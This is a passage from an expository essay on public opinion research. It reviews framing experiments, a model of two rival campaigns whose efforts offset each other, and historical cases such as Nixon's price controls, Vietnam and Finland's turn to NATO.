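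In an experiment built into an opinion survey, 85 percent of respondents would allow a hate group's rally when the question began by mentioning the importance of free speech, but only 45 percent would when it mentioned the risk of violence instead. Nearly all respondents already knew that free speech matters and that rallies can turn violent, so the 40-point difference probably comes from which consideration was on their minds when they answered. It is therefore weak evidence of how far a long campaign could shift opinion.

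Sniderman and Theriault also gave some respondents both frames. Their answers followed their general values more closely than those of respondents who had heard only one frame. This resembles the polarization pattern, since the two opposing frames largely offset each other, so people decided by their predispositions.

Later experiments mostly show that competition shrinks framing effects. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 of them and found medium effects on political attitudes and emotions overall. The effects were small in studies where frames competed, and effects on behavior were negligible. By a common convention, a medium effect is about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers spread) and a small one is about a fifth.

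This is probably the broadest experimental evidence that opposing messages offset each other. But it rests partly on comparisons between studies, and those with competing frames may have differed from the others in topic or method. Small effects also remained under competition, and one likely reason is that the competing arguments weren't equally good.

### Strong arguments against frequent ones

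The formula for survey answers gives every consideration the same weight. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) tested whether the quality or the number of messages matters more. Adults and college students read about a plan to manage urban growth or about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Chong and Druckman had used pretests to sort frames into strong and weak. For urban growth, preserving open space was a strong argument in favor, and the economic cost was a strong argument against. A weak argument against the plan was that voters lacked the competence to decide such issues.

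The frames' effects depended more on their strength than on how often participants saw them. Opposing strong frames tended to offset each other, while a strong frame usually had more influence than a weak one, even when the weak one appeared more often. A weak frame could backfire when people saw it next to a strong one, presumably because the contrast made it look worse.

This result may understate how much a real campaign gains by repeating its message. A campaign's argument has to reach people before it can persuade them, and repetition is one of the main ways to reach them. The experiment mostly removed this advantage, because participants read whatever the researchers gave them and a strong argument reached everyone assigned to it after a single showing.

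In the model, an argument must first reach people and then be accepted, so which side wins depends on both steps. Suppose people accept a strong argument 50 percent of the time they receive it and a weak one 10 percent of the time. If both reach 90 percent of the public, 45 percent accept the strong argument and 9 percent accept the weak one. If the strong argument reaches only 10 percent of the public, 5 percent accept it, fewer than the 9 percent who accept the weak one. Quality should therefore decide the outcome when both sides are well heard, and volume should decide it when one side reaches few people.

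A better-funded side can also spend its money on finding stronger arguments or making many different ones. Repeating one frame may give a reader nothing new to consider, while ten distinct reasons could each add a consideration. Experiments that repeat a single frame therefore understate the effect a large advantage in resources can have.

### Timing and conversation

Opposing messages offset each other best when people hear them together. *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) reports two experiments in which participants received competing messages either at the same time or days or weeks apart. Simultaneous messages neutralized each other. When time passed between messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. However, people who thought carefully about the first message had more stable opinions and gave that message more weight.

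In Coppock's experiments, between a third and a half of a message's original effect remained after ten days. At that rate, if one side's message moves opinion by five points and the other side replies ten days later with an equally persuasive one, about two points of the first effect remain, and the net shift is about three points toward the side that replied. So if one side stops campaigning near the end, the two sides' messages won't fully offset each other, even if both put in equal effort overall.

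Fading also limits what an unopposed side can achieve. Even if nobody replies, the side can't keep its gain unless it continues sending messages or people keep talking about the subject themselves.

Conversation can also expose people to opposing arguments that they didn't get from the media. Druckman and Nelson (2003), in *Framing and Deliberation*, had participants read an article about campaign finance reform that stressed either free speech or the influence of special interests. Some then discussed the issue. Talking with people who had read the same version did not change the framing effect, but talking with people who had read the other version eliminated it.

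This suggests that an opposing message can influence people well beyond its direct audience, as long as some of that audience talks to people who didn't hear it. But the disagreement in these conversations came from an article the researchers had given the other participants. If nearly everyone has heard the same side, most conversations will resemble the ones that left the framing effect intact. People may still raise objections from their own experience or values, though they are more likely to do so about food prices than about a distant war.

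### One-sided and two-sided news

There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. De Vreese and Boomgaarden (2006), in *Media Message Flows and Interpersonal Communication*, surveyed the same people twice and analyzed television news and national newspapers to compare a one-sided flow of news with a two-sided one. When the flow was one-sided, the news changed the opinions of people who knew little about politics, while politically sophisticated people responded to conversations instead. The news had no effect when the flow was two-sided.

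Offsetting messages would produce this result. In a balanced flow, someone who watches twice as much news receives twice as much of both sides, so heavy viewers shouldn't drift away from light viewers in either direction. The one-sided case makes it harder to argue that news can't persuade. However, De Vreese and Boomgaarden did not randomly assign people to flows, and a debate with one-sided coverage may differ in other ways. For example, it may concern a newer issue, on which people have fewer considerations in mind and are easier to persuade.

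De Vreese and Boomgaarden's result also differs from Zaller's mainstream pattern, in which the best informed people change their opinions most when leaders agree. Drawing on his theory, they had instead expected a one-sided flow to change the opinions of less sophisticated people. Zaller's model can produce either prediction, depending on how intense the news is.

This flexibility worries Dobrzynska and Blais, and their own case illustrates it. They had classed free trade in 1988 as an intense but unfamiliar issue and expected awareness to matter a lot. When it didn't, a defender of the model could say that Canadians had been familiar with the issue after all. The two-message version is even more flexible, because its predictions also depend on the relative strength of the two streams and on people's prior opinions.

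The kind of content analysis de Vreese and Boomgaarden used removes some of that freedom because it measures the balance of messages without reference to public opinion.

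## Why rival campaigns match each other and what that can explain

Opposing messages offset each other only while both sides keep sending them. Both sides usually do in elections, because two campaigns that want to win the same race and pay similar prices will each buy ads until another one isn't worth the price. At that point, an extra ad can have little effect even when campaigning as a whole has a large one.

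### A contest between two campaigns

Suppose campaigns A and B put in efforts x_A and x_B, measured in some unit such as a day of advertising across a state. Compared with a race in which nobody campaigns, A's gain in percentage points is

gain to A = β[ln(1 + x_A) − ln(1 + x_B)]

Here β stands for how persuasive campaigning is, and ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more and more slowly, so each unit of effort adds less than the one before. A small increase in A's effort adds β/(1 + x_A) points per unit.

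Let each point of support be worth v to a campaign, and let each unit of effort cost c. A adds effort as long as the next unit brings in more than it costs, so it stops where

v × β/(1 + x_A) = c, or x_A = vβ/c − 1

B faces the same problem, so if its stakes and costs are the same as A's, it chooses the same effort. The campaigns match without copying each other, since x_B does not appear in A's solution. With equal effort, the two logarithms are equal and the net effect is zero.

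Dividing the stopping condition by v gives the marginal effect at the stopping point, β/(1 + x_A) = c/v. The right-hand side does not depend on persuasiveness. If campaigning works better, both sides do more of it until the last unit again only just covers its cost. An experiment that adds one unit of effort therefore measures the ratio of costs to stakes, and we can learn little from it about what the whole campaign achieves.

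With β = 4 and c/v = 0.2, each side chooses 19 units. One more unit would gain A about 0.2 points (4 × ln(21/20)). If B didn't campaign, A's 19 units would gain it about 12 points (4 × ln 20). These parameters are illustrative and don't come from a real campaign. The table varies β and keeps costs and stakes fixed.

| Persuasiveness (β) | Effort by each side | Net effect (points) | One more unit from A | A's campaign if B is silent |
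|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.18 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 19 | 0 | 0.20 | 12.0 |
| 8 | 39 | 0 | 0.20 | 29.5 |

A researcher who measured only the net and marginal effects could hardly tell these three worlds apart. Effort does differ between them, so heavy spending suggests that campaigning works, but only if campaigns know how well their spending works. Mutz's doubts about consultants apply here. If consultants overrate their ads, campaigns will spend too much, and the marginal effect will be smaller than c/v.

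The contest is also an arms race. If both campaigns cut their effort from 19 units to zero, the result would be the same and each would save money. But a campaign that stopped alone would lose 12 points and save effort worth 3.8 points.

Two of the assumptions matter a good deal. One is that campaigns can raise as much money as they want to spend. A campaign with a fixed budget stops when the money runs out, so its marginal effect does depend on β. The other is the shape of the curve, because estimating an unopposed effect from a marginal one requires knowing, or assuming, how fast returns diminish. Suppose an experiment finds that one more unit of effort after the first 19 gains about 0.2 points. If returns don't diminish at all, the first 19 units gained 3.8 points. If gains grow with the square root of effort, they gained about 7.6, and if gains grow with the logarithm, about 12.

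### How closely real rivals match

In *Electoral Campaigns as Dynamic Contests*, Acharya, Grillo and colleagues (2023) analyze a richer version of this contest, in which candidates spread their money over many weeks and leads in the polls fade. One form of their model uses the difference between the logarithms of the two candidates' spending. If the candidates care only about winning, both spend everything they have, and the ratio of their spending equals the ratio of their budgets. If they also value leftover money, the ratio depends on how much each values it, so a candidate who values a dollar twice as much as the rival does spends half as much. Rivals therefore match exactly only if they have equal budgets in the first case, or value leftover money equally in the second.

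In that second version, both sides spend more when the stakes are higher and less when the race is lopsided. A candidate who is far behind has little to gain from another ad and so spends less, which lets the leader spend less too.

Because leads fade, rival candidates both spend more as the election approaches, which concentrates messages from both sides in the final weeks. In the logarithmic form, if 80 percent of a lead survives from one week to the next, both candidates should raise their spending by 25 percent a week. In the Senate races that Acharya and colleagues studied, average weekly TV spending did rise about fivefold, from $196,000 eleven weeks before the election to $1 million in the last full week.

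They tested the prediction of equal timing on 601 races for the House, Senate and governor between 2000 and 2014. In 80 percent of the weeks, the two candidates spent shares of their remaining budgets that were within ten percentage points of each other. This is weaker support than it sounds, because early on candidates spent only 2 to 4 percent of what they had left, so their shares could hardly differ by ten points. Late in the campaign, the proportion of weeks in which their shares were that close fell as low as 62 percent. The sample also leaves out races in which one candidate spent nothing for more than half the period. Candidates who time their spending alike may still spend very different amounts. In races for governor, the average gap between rivals was more than half of average spending.

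Rival presidential campaigns have recently spent closer to equal amounts. In *Motivated or Mobilized*, Miller (2025) estimates that in the ten most contested states, the Democratic campaign spent $153 million and the Republican campaign $155 million in 2016, followed by $392 million and $416 million in 2020 (all in 2020 dollars). In 2008, however, the Democrats spent $257 million and the Republicans $158 million. The Republican nominee had accepted public funding that came with a spending limit, while the Democrat had turned it down.

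### What cancellation can't explain

When rival campaigns roughly match, their effects cancel out, which explains why polls stay flat through an expensive campaign but can't by itself explain why field experiments find no effect. When an experiment tests an extra message from one side, the other side's campaign reaches the treatment and control groups alike, so comparing the groups shows the full effect of that message. If every message were powerful and the two sides canceled out, experiments would find large effects.

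The null results would be easier to reconcile with cancellation if an ad won over some viewers and drove away as many others. Coppock and colleagues looked for this pattern in their 59 experiments on presidential ads. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similarly small amounts, and attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, so the small average effect doesn't seem to result from large effects in opposite directions.

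Something must therefore make the extra message weak. It may be saturation, where returns diminish and voters have already heard so much that another message adds little. Or it may be resistance, where fixed predispositions, above all party loyalty, stop most voters from moving however little they have heard. The next table gives illustrative numbers for cancellation, saturation and resistance when both sides put in 19 units. In the cancellation column, every unit is equally powerful. The saturation column uses the contest model with β = 4, and in the resistance column each unit is worth only 0.05 points.

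| Effect in points | Cancellation alone | Saturation | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal campaigns | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A's first unit of effort | 0.63 | 2.8 | 0.05 |
| One more unit after 19 | 0.63 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| A's whole campaign if B is silent | 12 | 12 | 1 |

All three explanations in the table predict flat polls, so flat polls can't be used to tell them apart. Testing an extra message late in a big campaign rules out the explanation in the first column but barely separates the other two, saturation and resistance. To separate those, researchers need to test messages in places, at times or on subjects where voters have heard little. Messages should work much better there if saturation is the explanation, but be about as weak as anywhere else if it is resistance.

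The explanations can all be partly true. Loyal partisans may resist while the remaining voters become saturated, and the two campaigns may still cancel out among those who can be persuaded. How much each explanation contributes matters because an unopposed campaign would be powerful only to the extent that voters are saturated.

### Large effects behind flat averages

Some evidence does show sizable effects offsetting each other. In *Messages Received*, Bartels (1993) used interviews with the same 758 Americans in February, June and September 1980, as Ronald Reagan challenged President Jimmy Carter. He examined 37 opinions and perceptions, such as whether Carter was a strong leader, and corrected for random error in the answers. Regular viewers of network news shifted an average of 3 to 6 points on a 100-point scale relative to people who rarely watched, depending on the kind of question.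 Newspaper readers shifted about half as much.

Many of these shifts cancelled out. Watching the news lowered people's ratings of Carter's competence by about 5 points between February and June, then raised them by about 4 between June and September. Each estimate has a standard error of around 3 points, so neither is reliable on its own. In other cases, the news affected views of both candidates similarly, so their relative standing didn't change. Comparing only February with September, or looking only at the gap between the candidates, would have missed much of the movement.

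This supports the idea that small net effects can hide larger ones, but not the contest model in particular. Bartels measured exposure to news coverage that reversed direction over time, not two campaigns matching each other's spending. He also did not assign people to watch television. He concludes that consistent messages favoring one side would probably move opinion a good deal over time, but he bases this on Zaller's work, and the 1980 campaign offered no such case.

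In *Is Public Opinion Stable*, Druckman and Leeper (2011) try to explain why polls usually show a steady public while experiments show individuals who change their minds easily. They reanalyze one of the *Dynamic Public Opinion* experiments, in which participants read arguments about the Patriot Act, the law that widened police and surveillance powers after September 11, 2001. The arguments stressed either terrorism or civil liberties. Among the 575 people whom the researchers had led to form weak opinions, individuals mostly followed the latest argument, but average support barely changed, from 4.40 on a seven-point scale to 4.38 about ten days later.

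Average opinion stayed stable in the experiment partly because the researchers gave the two arguments to equal numbers of people. The result shows that opposing effects can cancel out, but whether they do outside the laboratory depends on the actual balance of messages. The two arguments about the Patriot Act appeared about equally often in the *New York Times* from 2001 to 2005, and national polls on the law barely moved. But one newspaper is weak evidence of what the whole country heard, and opinion would also have stayed stable if most people had already made up their minds.

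Druckman and Leeper consider that possibility as well. Pollsters mostly ask about prominent subjects, on which people tend to hold firm views, whereas experimenters choose obscure ones so that opinions can change. This difference in subjects may partly explain why polls are steady while individuals seem changeable. Random errors in survey answers add to the contrast, since they make individuals look fickle but average out across a large sample.

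### Saturation or resistance

People in battleground states see far more campaign ads than people elsewhere, so if advertising had saturated them, one more ad should affect them less. Coppock and colleagues found no clear difference between the two groups in 2016, and they take this as a sign that an ad's effect may not depend on how many others are on the air. They also tested some ads in more than one week, and each worked about equally well every time.

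Their figures are less decisive than that suggests. For candidates' favorability, the difference between battleground and other states was almost zero (−0.008 scale points in the table reprinted in the *Errata*). For vote choice, however, ads were an estimated 1.7 points less effective in battleground states, with a standard error of 1 point. That would be a large difference, since the average ad in the study moved vote choice by only 0.7 points, and it is in the direction expected under saturation. It could be due to chance, but the test can't rule out saturation. In one of their two analyses of vote choice, ads also became significantly less effective as election day approached.

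In *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small*, Broockman and Kalla (2023) tested saturation with information about a candidate rather than with ads. They ran four survey experiments during the 2020 presidential race, with 113,742 participants and 291 messages for or against Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Voters knew less about Biden than about Trump, who had been president for nearly four years, as one of the researchers explains in the Niskanen Center's *When information about candidates persuades voters*. Messages about Biden were much more persuasive than messages about Trump. Messages with more information also worked better, and some moved partisans to defect from their own party's candidate.

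Fixed party loyalty doesn't easily explain this result. Voters knew Biden's party as well as they knew Trump's, so if loyalty alone made messages weak, messages about the two men should have been equally weak. Participants in the experiments saw messages they might never have noticed in daily life, so the results don't prove that a campaign could have moved as many votes. But they do show that persuasion fails partly because of what voters already know.

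The two sets of results are compatible if persuasion depends less on the number of ads than on how much voters already know about the candidates. A voter in Ohio saw many more ads in 2016 than a voter in California, but both had heard about Trump and Hillary Clinton for years. That knowledge would make ads weak in every state, roughly as Coppock and colleagues found. If voters kept learning about the candidates during the campaign, that would also explain why the same canvassing moved Ohio voters in late summer but not in the final weeks, as Kalla and Broockman reported.

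Bartels models mathematically how people's opinions become harder to change as they accumulate knowledge. He treats a person's opinion as an average of her earlier opinion and what the new messages imply, each weighted by how much information lies behind it. If old information has twice the weight of new, a message 30 points more favorable than her present view moves her by 10 points. He estimates that a little over a third of the information voters had in September 1980 about the candidates and issues had reached them since February. Without his correction for random error in voters' answers, the figure would have been more than 80 percent.

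This makes saturation and resistance harder to separate. A voter who is unmoved by an ad in October may be drawing on years of earlier messages, so what looks like a fixed predisposition may be the result of past persuasion. Bartels thinks the media probably shaped those earlier opinions too, though his interviews began too late to show it. The contest model's 12 points fit a new issue or an unknown candidate better than a familiar president, because the model assumes an audience that starts out knowing nothing.

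Other researchers put more weight on party loyalty. Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, argue that sizable persuasion is very unlikely in real elections. They think studies that isolate a single ad overstate its effect, because they remove it from the many other messages in a real campaign or test it before voters' party identities are fully activated. A campaign with no opponent would compete with fewer other messages, but party identity would still limit how much it could persuade voters.

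### Estimates for whole campaigns

The explanations differ most over what would happen if a whole campaign stopped, which experiments have only partly tested. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a randomized field test of digital ads that appeared more than 1.1 million times, but found only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout*, studied an $8.9 million program that showed anti-Trump and pro-Biden social media ads to voters in five battleground states for eight months of the 2020 race. On average, the ads neither raised nor lowered turnout.

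Eight months of ads is a much larger dose than one leaflet, so this result counts against the view that effects are small because treatments are small. But it still measures the effect of adding ads to an enormous campaign, since voters who didn't get the program's ads saw everything else both parties were doing.

Miller estimates the missing quantity with a structural model, a set of equations for how voters and campaigns behave, which he fits to county results from the 2008 to 2020 presidential elections. In the model, campaigns divide their money among the battleground states to maximize their chance of winning, and people vote if they care enough about the result and think the race is close enough. A party's campaigning makes its own supporters keener to vote and discourages the other side's supporters about a quarter as strongly.

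The results look much like what the contest model predicts. At the parties' actual spending levels, one more vote cost over $250, while the average vote gained cost about $150, because the campaigns mobilized the easiest supporters first. Compared with no campaigning, the two campaigns together added 2.9 million votes per election in the battleground states, or 4.4 percentage points of turnout. The Democrats gained 1.59 million of these votes and the Republicans 1.31 million, so the Democrats' net advantage was under 0.3 million.

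Miller also simulates a cap that cuts both parties' budgets to $84.1 million, adjusted for inflation. In 2020 this would have removed about three-quarters of each side's spending without changing the electoral vote. Nearly 2 million fewer people would have voted. But if only the Democrats had stopped campaigning, they would have lost almost 1.5 million votes per election and won one of the four elections instead of three.

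These large totals concern turnout. Miller's model doesn't allow voters to switch parties, so it can't show that unopposed campaigns change minds. Even the turnout figures rest on strong assumptions. No battleground state went without a campaign in these years, so the zero-effort case is extrapolated along an assumed curve. Miller tested four curves, and the square root fitted best. It had the mildest diminishing returns, so a straighter line might have fitted better still. He also treats all other states as having no campaign. If something else raises turnout in battleground states, such as heavier news coverage, the estimated effect of the parties' campaigns may include it.

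As a check on his model, Miller compared counties in the same state that received different amounts of advertising. He found no discernible effect on turnout, but a party that advertised more won a larger share of the vote. This is nearly the reverse of his model, in which campaigns work mainly by getting their own supporters to the polls. The result of Aggarwal and colleagues also fits the county comparison better than it fits the model. Miller has shown that small marginal effects and large total effects can coexist in a model of real elections, but not that they coexist in the elections themselves.

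### Why a missing side tends to find a voice

The contest model also suggests why one-sided flows often don't last. A campaign gains the most from spending when it has spent nothing. If A puts in 19 units and B none, for example, B's first unit gains 2.8 points, about fourteen times what A would gain from one more. Acharya and colleagues assume a stronger version of this in their model, where the benefit of spending becomes extremely large as spending approaches zero.

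The same incentive can tempt a politician to break a consensus. Suppose both parties and 70 percent of voters support a war, and five candidates are competing in a primary. If all five support the war, none gains an advantage from that position. If one opposes it and wins the 30 percent of voters who object, the other four split the remaining 70 percent, an average of 17.5 percent each. The dissenter can then finish first with a minority position, and the campaign gives voters arguments they haven't heard before. In a two-candidate general election, the same 30 percent would lose, so a consensus should be easier to break where there are primaries or many parties.

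This is an argument from incentives, and neither Acharya and colleagues nor Miller studied politicians who broke with a consensus. In the model, B stays silent if even its first unit costs more than it brings in, that is, when c/v is at least as large as β. In the example with β = 4, speaking would have to cost twenty times as much relative to the stakes as it does for an ordinary campaign. A government that jails its critics can raise the cost that far, and a party that ends a dissenter's career may too.

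The stakes can also be too low to provoke opposition. Few voters choose a candidate over a technical regulation, so a politician gains almost nothing by attacking one. Someone who breaks a consensus bears the whole burden but shares the benefit with everyone on the same side, so each potential dissenter has a reason to wait for another to go first. A side that is hopelessly behind may give up, like the trailing candidate who saves money for later. Sometimes leaders agree because the evidence is good or because hardly anyone objects, and a dissenter would then have no audience. One-sided flows that last in a free country are therefore likely to concern subjects on which the public was already easy to persuade, which adds to the selection bias Zaller described.

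A late reply may not fully undo the effects of earlier messages. In the Patriot Act experiment, people who formed firm opinions from the first argument kept them, and they rated the opposing argument less effective than did people who read that argument first. A politician who responds after months of one-sided messages may face many voters with similarly firm opinions.

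## Opinion change when political leaders agree

Politicians have incentives to break a consensus, but some consensuses last for months or years, most often at the start of a war. In several of these cases, polls taken before and after leaders came together recorded large changes in opinion. The polls alone can't show that the leaders caused these changes. An event such as an invasion may have moved both leaders and the public, or leaders may have guessed where opinion was heading and adopted that position first. In a crisis, people may also rally to their government out of fear or solidarity, whatever arguments they hear. The most useful cases are those that rule out some of these explanations.

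### Nixon's price controls

In August 1971, President Richard Nixon announced on television that he was imposing wage and price controls, which he had consistently opposed until then. Commentators across the political spectrum immediately praised the surprise decision. A Columbia University survey of political activists was under way at the time. Zaller (1992), in *The mainstream and polarization effects*, reports that support for controls among Republican activists rose almost overnight from 37 to 82 percent. Democratic activists, who had mostly favored controls already, hardly changed. Among the public as a whole, support rose by about 10 points between Gallup polls taken before and after the speech.

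The change in opinion wasn't a wartime rally, because nobody was in physical danger. Events are a poor explanation too, because inflation had been a worry for some time and did not suddenly worsen that week.

The possibility that Nixon was anticipating public opinion is harder to rule out. In a White House tape from February 1971, quoted by Econlib (2016), he remarked on the "strong support" for controls, particularly from people like Arthur Burns, the chairman of the Federal Reserve. Reason's *Popularity Does Not = Prudence* cites the historian Allen Matusow for a survey in which 75 percent of Americans backed the freeze after the announcement. If support had risen by only about 10 points, most people probably liked the idea before Nixon adopted it. That helps explain why he chose controls, but not why Republican activists changed their minds afterward.

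The 10-point change among the general public is the better measure of how far united leaders can move opinion. The 45-point jump is a poor guide because it occurred among activists, who follow their party unusually closely, and their party had just changed sides. Even 10 points is a large change for one speech and a few weeks of favorable comment.

### American internationalism and the Second World War

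In a November 1935 poll, 71 percent of Americans opposed joining other nations to stop an aggressor (reproduced in Albion Alumni's *Public Opinion On U.S. Neutrality & Defense*). By January 1941, 60 percent thought it was more important to help England, even at the risk of war, than to stay out of the war (Teaching American History, *Gallup Polls, January 1940–January 1941*). That October, 62 percent approved of the navy shooting at German ships on sight (Teaching American History, *Gallup Polls, April–October 1941*).

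Leaders were divided in these years. Isolationists in Congress fought President Franklin Roosevelt's aid to Britain, and the aviator Charles Lindbergh drew large crowds with speeches against it. Opinion still changed a great deal, and the timing suggests that the war itself was the main cause. *Poll* (1941), a newspaper release from Gallup's institute, gives the share of Americans who thought entering the First World War had been a mistake. It was 64 percent in April 1937 and still 59 percent in November 1939, two months after Germany invaded Poland. By December 1940, after Germany had overrun much of Western Europe, it had fallen to 39 percent.

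In January 1941, only 12 percent of Americans would have voted to enter the war. Rauchway, in *Historians and the isolationists*, finds only a very slight shift in opinion toward entry over the rest of the year, even though Roosevelt was steadily taking the country closer to the fighting. But Roosevelt didn't ask for a declaration of war until after Pearl Harbor, so we don't know whether he could have persuaded people to support one earlier.

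The Japanese attack in December 1941 ended the argument in Congress, where only one member voted against war with Japan. In his book *In Time of War* (2009), the political scientist Adam Berinsky argues that the public's support for the war after the attack shows the influence of party leaders. As Good Authority's *Public Opinion Dynamics during Wartime* summarizes his argument, both parties supported the war and the public followed, despite the terrible losses. Berinsky thinks most people know too little about a war to weigh its harms against its benefits, so they take their position from leaders they trust. In a comment reproduced by MIT Political Science (2026), he acknowledges that attacks such as Pearl Harbor and September 11 affected support for war.

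The attack on Pearl Harbor is the obvious explanation for the change in December 1941. Agreement among leaders better explains why support held for more than three years afterward, since a rally usually fades. In *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force*, Maxey (2025) describes the early boosts in support for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq as short-term. But the United States was also winning for most of its time in World War II, and no comparable public heard its leaders argue against the war, so the effect of agreement is hard to isolate.

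By 1945, about seven in ten Americans told pollsters that the country should take an active part in world affairs. Prominent Republicans who had been isolationists, such as Senator Arthur Vandenberg, had also changed their minds by then. Because the war had persuaded both leaders and the public, the polls can't separate the war's effect on public opinion from the leaders' effect. Polls of this period are also less reliable than modern ones, partly because interviewers could often choose whom to question as long as they filled certain quotas. Researchers left these polls almost untouched for 60 years, until Berinsky, Powell and colleagues made more than 400 of them usable in *Revisiting Public Opinion in the 1930s and 1940s*.

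### Vietnam from consensus to division

The Vietnam War is a better test because leaders agreed at first and then split. In August 1964, the Senate voted 88 to 2 for the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which authorized President Lyndon Johnson to use force. Gallup found in August 1965 that about 60 percent of Americans did not think sending troops had been a mistake. *Victory Has Many Friends* (Eichenberg, 2005) cites figures from the political scientist John Mueller showing that support reached its lowest point, 28 percent, in May 1971. By then, many senators and much of the press had turned against the war.

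The fall in support could just as well be due to casualties and the lack of progress. Zaller's best evidence that messages mattered is that between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war while highly informed liberals turned against it. The government's case was getting louder and reaching people who had missed it before. A much quieter antiwar message had also appeared, but only people who followed politics closely were likely to hear it. Both groups lived through the same events, so events alone can't easily explain why they moved in opposite directions.

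Enns (2007), in *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion*, disputes Zaller's account. Zaller had surveys from only four points in time, two years apart. Enns used 41 Gallup polls that asked whether people approved of how the president was handling Vietnam. If Zaller is right, the least informed should have changed their opinions later than the best informed, because new messages take longer to reach them. Instead, approval among people with only an elementary education rose and fell with approval among people who had been to college, with a correlation of 0.87.

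Enns's explanation is that the balance of the messages people receive matters, not the number. Suppose the news contains 20 messages in favor of the war and 10 against. An inattentive person who takes in a tenth of them gets two in favor and one against. An attentive person who takes in nine-tenths gets 18 in favor and nine against. For both, two-thirds of the messages favor the war, and if the balance in the news changes, it changes for both at the same time. Zaller's own formula for survey answers, L / (L + C), gives this result when people start with very few considerations.

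To test the idea, Enns counted supportive and hostile events in the *New York Times*'s coverage of Vietnam and compared them with 14 poll-to-poll changes in approval in 1966 and 1967. When the supportive share rose by 10 percentage points, approval rose by about 3 points among people with an elementary education and 2 among those who had attended college. The second estimate is too imprecise to show that the college group responded less.

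These results make it doubtful that inattentive people lag far behind, but they are weaker evidence against the rest of Zaller's account. Education is only a rough measure of political awareness. Approving of the president's handling of a war also differs from supporting the war, because a hawk may disapprove of a president who isn't fighting hard enough. Enns found that well-educated Democrats and Republicans moved together from 1965 to 1968, whereas Zaller expects informed hawks and doves to have moved apart. But the main division over the war in those years was within the Democratic Party, so comparing the parties could easily miss it.

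If Enns is right about the balance of messages, a one-sided flow should move inattentive people about as much as attentive ones, as long as they receive some of it. The potential effect on the whole public would then be larger than in Zaller's model, where many people miss all but the most prominent messages.

### The Gulf crisis and Finland's turn to NATO

In 1988, only 18 percent of Americans were willing to send troops to defend Saudi Arabia against an attack by Iran. Two years later, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait and was threatening Saudi Arabia, more than 75 percent favored sending troops. Zaller attributes the difference to the invasion and the attention it got in the news. President George H. W. Bush's decision to send troops met little opposition at first, so the case also fits the idea that people follow united leaders. But the 1988 question was about a hypothetical crisis, while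 the later one was about a real crisis with a different enemy, so the two figures don't measure a change of opinion about the same thing.

Opinion became less favorable once Bush began preparing to attack. According to MERIP's *The Media and the Polls* (1993), a poll on November 20, 1990 found most Americans increasingly worried that he had been too quick to commit forces and too slow to pursue diplomacy. Approval of his handling of the crisis fell to about 50 percent. By January, most Democrats in Congress were voting against war. As in Vietnam, support was high when leaders agreed and lower when they didn't, but here the policy had also changed from defending Saudi Arabia to driving the Iraqi army out of Kuwait.

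Poll results from the Gulf crisis also depend heavily on question wording. Mueller calculated that 28 percent of Americans were willing to "initiate war", while 65 percent were willing to "use military force". Two polls can therefore differ by 37 points without anyone changing their mind.

In Finland, the public moved toward NATO membership before its leaders did. Early in 2022, fewer than a third of Finns wanted to join, and Prime Minister Sanna Marin called an application during her term very unlikely. Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24. Within days, a poll for the public broadcaster Yle put support at just over half, and by early May it was about three-quarters. Marin and President Sauli Niinistö announced their support on May 12, and parliament voted 188 to 8 for membership a few days later.

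Support first jumped by more than 20 points before either leader had endorsed membership, so the invasion must explain most of that rise. The later rise may be partly due to politicians who came out in favor during the spring. A researcher who compared only the January and late May polls, and saw that parliament was nearly unanimous in between, could easily attribute the whole increase to the leaders.

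### How far opinion usually moves

Historians and political scientists remember these cases because opinion moved so much. In *What Moves Public Opinion?* (1987), Page, Shapiro and Dempsey took a wider sample of 80 pairs of American polls. In each pair, the same organization had repeated a policy question word for word, about three months apart on average. Opinion typically changed by only about 5 percentage points. Research assistants who did not know how opinion had changed read summaries of network television news and recorded who supported and who opposed each policy.

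The table gives the estimated effect of one mildly favorable story between the two polls.

| Who the story was about | Change in support (points) |
|---|---|
| News commentators and reporters | 4.3 |
| Experts | 3.4 |
| Opposition party | 0.4 |
| The president | 0.3 |
| Interest groups | −0.4 |
| Courts | −2.0 |

Only the figures for commentators, experts and courts clearly differ from zero. When Page and colleagues added all the sources together, news between the polls had almost no detectable effect. A count of messages on each side may therefore be a poor measure of how one-sided a flow is, because people believe some speakers much more readily than others.

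Page and colleagues doubt that a single comment by a newsreader can shift national opinion by four points. They suspect that commentary reflects something broader, such as agreement among leaders or a slant in the rest of the coverage. If so, the 4.3 points are partly an indirect measure of consensus. The figure could also arise if commentators noticed where opinion was going, although they often spoke soon after the first poll, before the change had shown up in the second.

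A president's popularity seems to affect how much he can change public opinion. Page and colleagues estimate that a popular president who keeps speaking on a subject can gain 5 to 10 points of public support over several months, while an unpopular one gains none. In 1979, President Jimmy Carter was trying to win support for SALT II, an arms control treaty with the Soviet Union, while his approval rating was 43 percent and falling. Retired generals and arms experts spoke out against the treaty, and support for it dropped by 19 points between June and November.

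Support for the policies in the sample fell by an average of 2.7 points between the two polls. Page and colleagues think it fell because pollsters tend to ask about a proposal when it's new and in the news, after its backers have made their case but while its critics are only starting to be heard. High support for a new policy may therefore often come from a short one-sided flow of information, and some of that support fades once critics respond.

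### The Charlottetown Accord

In October 1992, about 55 percent of Canadian voters rejected the Charlottetown Accord in a referendum, even though nearly everyone in power supported it. The accord would have recognized Quebec as a distinct society, reformed the Senate and established Indigenous self-government. Its supporters included Prime Minister Brian Mulroney, all ten provincial premiers and the leaders of the three largest parties in the federal parliament, and early polls had been encouraging.

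Politically aware Canadians were the most likely to approve of the accord, as Zaller's model predicts. But Dobrzynska and Blais's comparison with free trade makes it doubtful that agreement among leaders was the reason.

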